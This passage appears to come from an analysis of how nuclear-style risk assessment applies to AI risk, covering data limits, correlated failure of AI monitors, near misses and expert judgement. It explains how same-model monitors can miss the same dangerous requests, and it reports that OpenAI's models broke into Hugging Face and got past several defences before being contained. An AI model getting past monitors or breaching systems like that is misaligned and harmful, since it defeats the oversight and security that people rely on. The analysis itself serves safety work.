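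Reactors contain many similar pumps and valves, and engineers have recorded their failures for decades. A pump also behaves much the same from year to year. AI evaluators can run a model thousands of times, but a better model often replaces it within months. Climate scientists can use well-tested physics to predict conditions they have never observed, but no comparable theory exists for predicting how many people will attempt a biological attack or how much a chatbot will change votes. Even climate estimates become much less certain once they depend on human behaviour, as Callahan and Mankin's work illustrates.

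Common-cause failure applies to AI safeguards. Suppose a company uses three AI monitors to catch dangerous requests, and each misses 1% of them. If all three are versions of the same model, a request that one misses may get past the others too, and the combined miss rate could be close to 1% instead of the one in a million expected if the misses were independent. The company would have to test all three monitors on the same requests to measure the combined rate.

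Near misses could also be useful, especially in the cyber chain, where real incidents are common. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they got through several defences before the company's staff contained them. Under the NRC's method, analysts would estimate how likely the remaining defences were to fail too. Nobody has good data on how often a security team misses such an attack, so the estimate would be little more than a guess. But companies could still record which safeguards failed and which one stopped the attack, and see whether attacks were getting further over time.

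The biological chain has no known near misses of this kind, so its risk models rely heavily on expert judgement. Lewis and colleagues did not object to that in itself, noting that betting odds at horse races are also opinions and match the results remarkably well over time. But bettors see thousands of races, while analysts have no observed AI-assisted epidemic to check their estimates against. The reviewers advised analysts with so little data to map the possible sequences and state the limits of their knowledge, without trying to put a number on everything.
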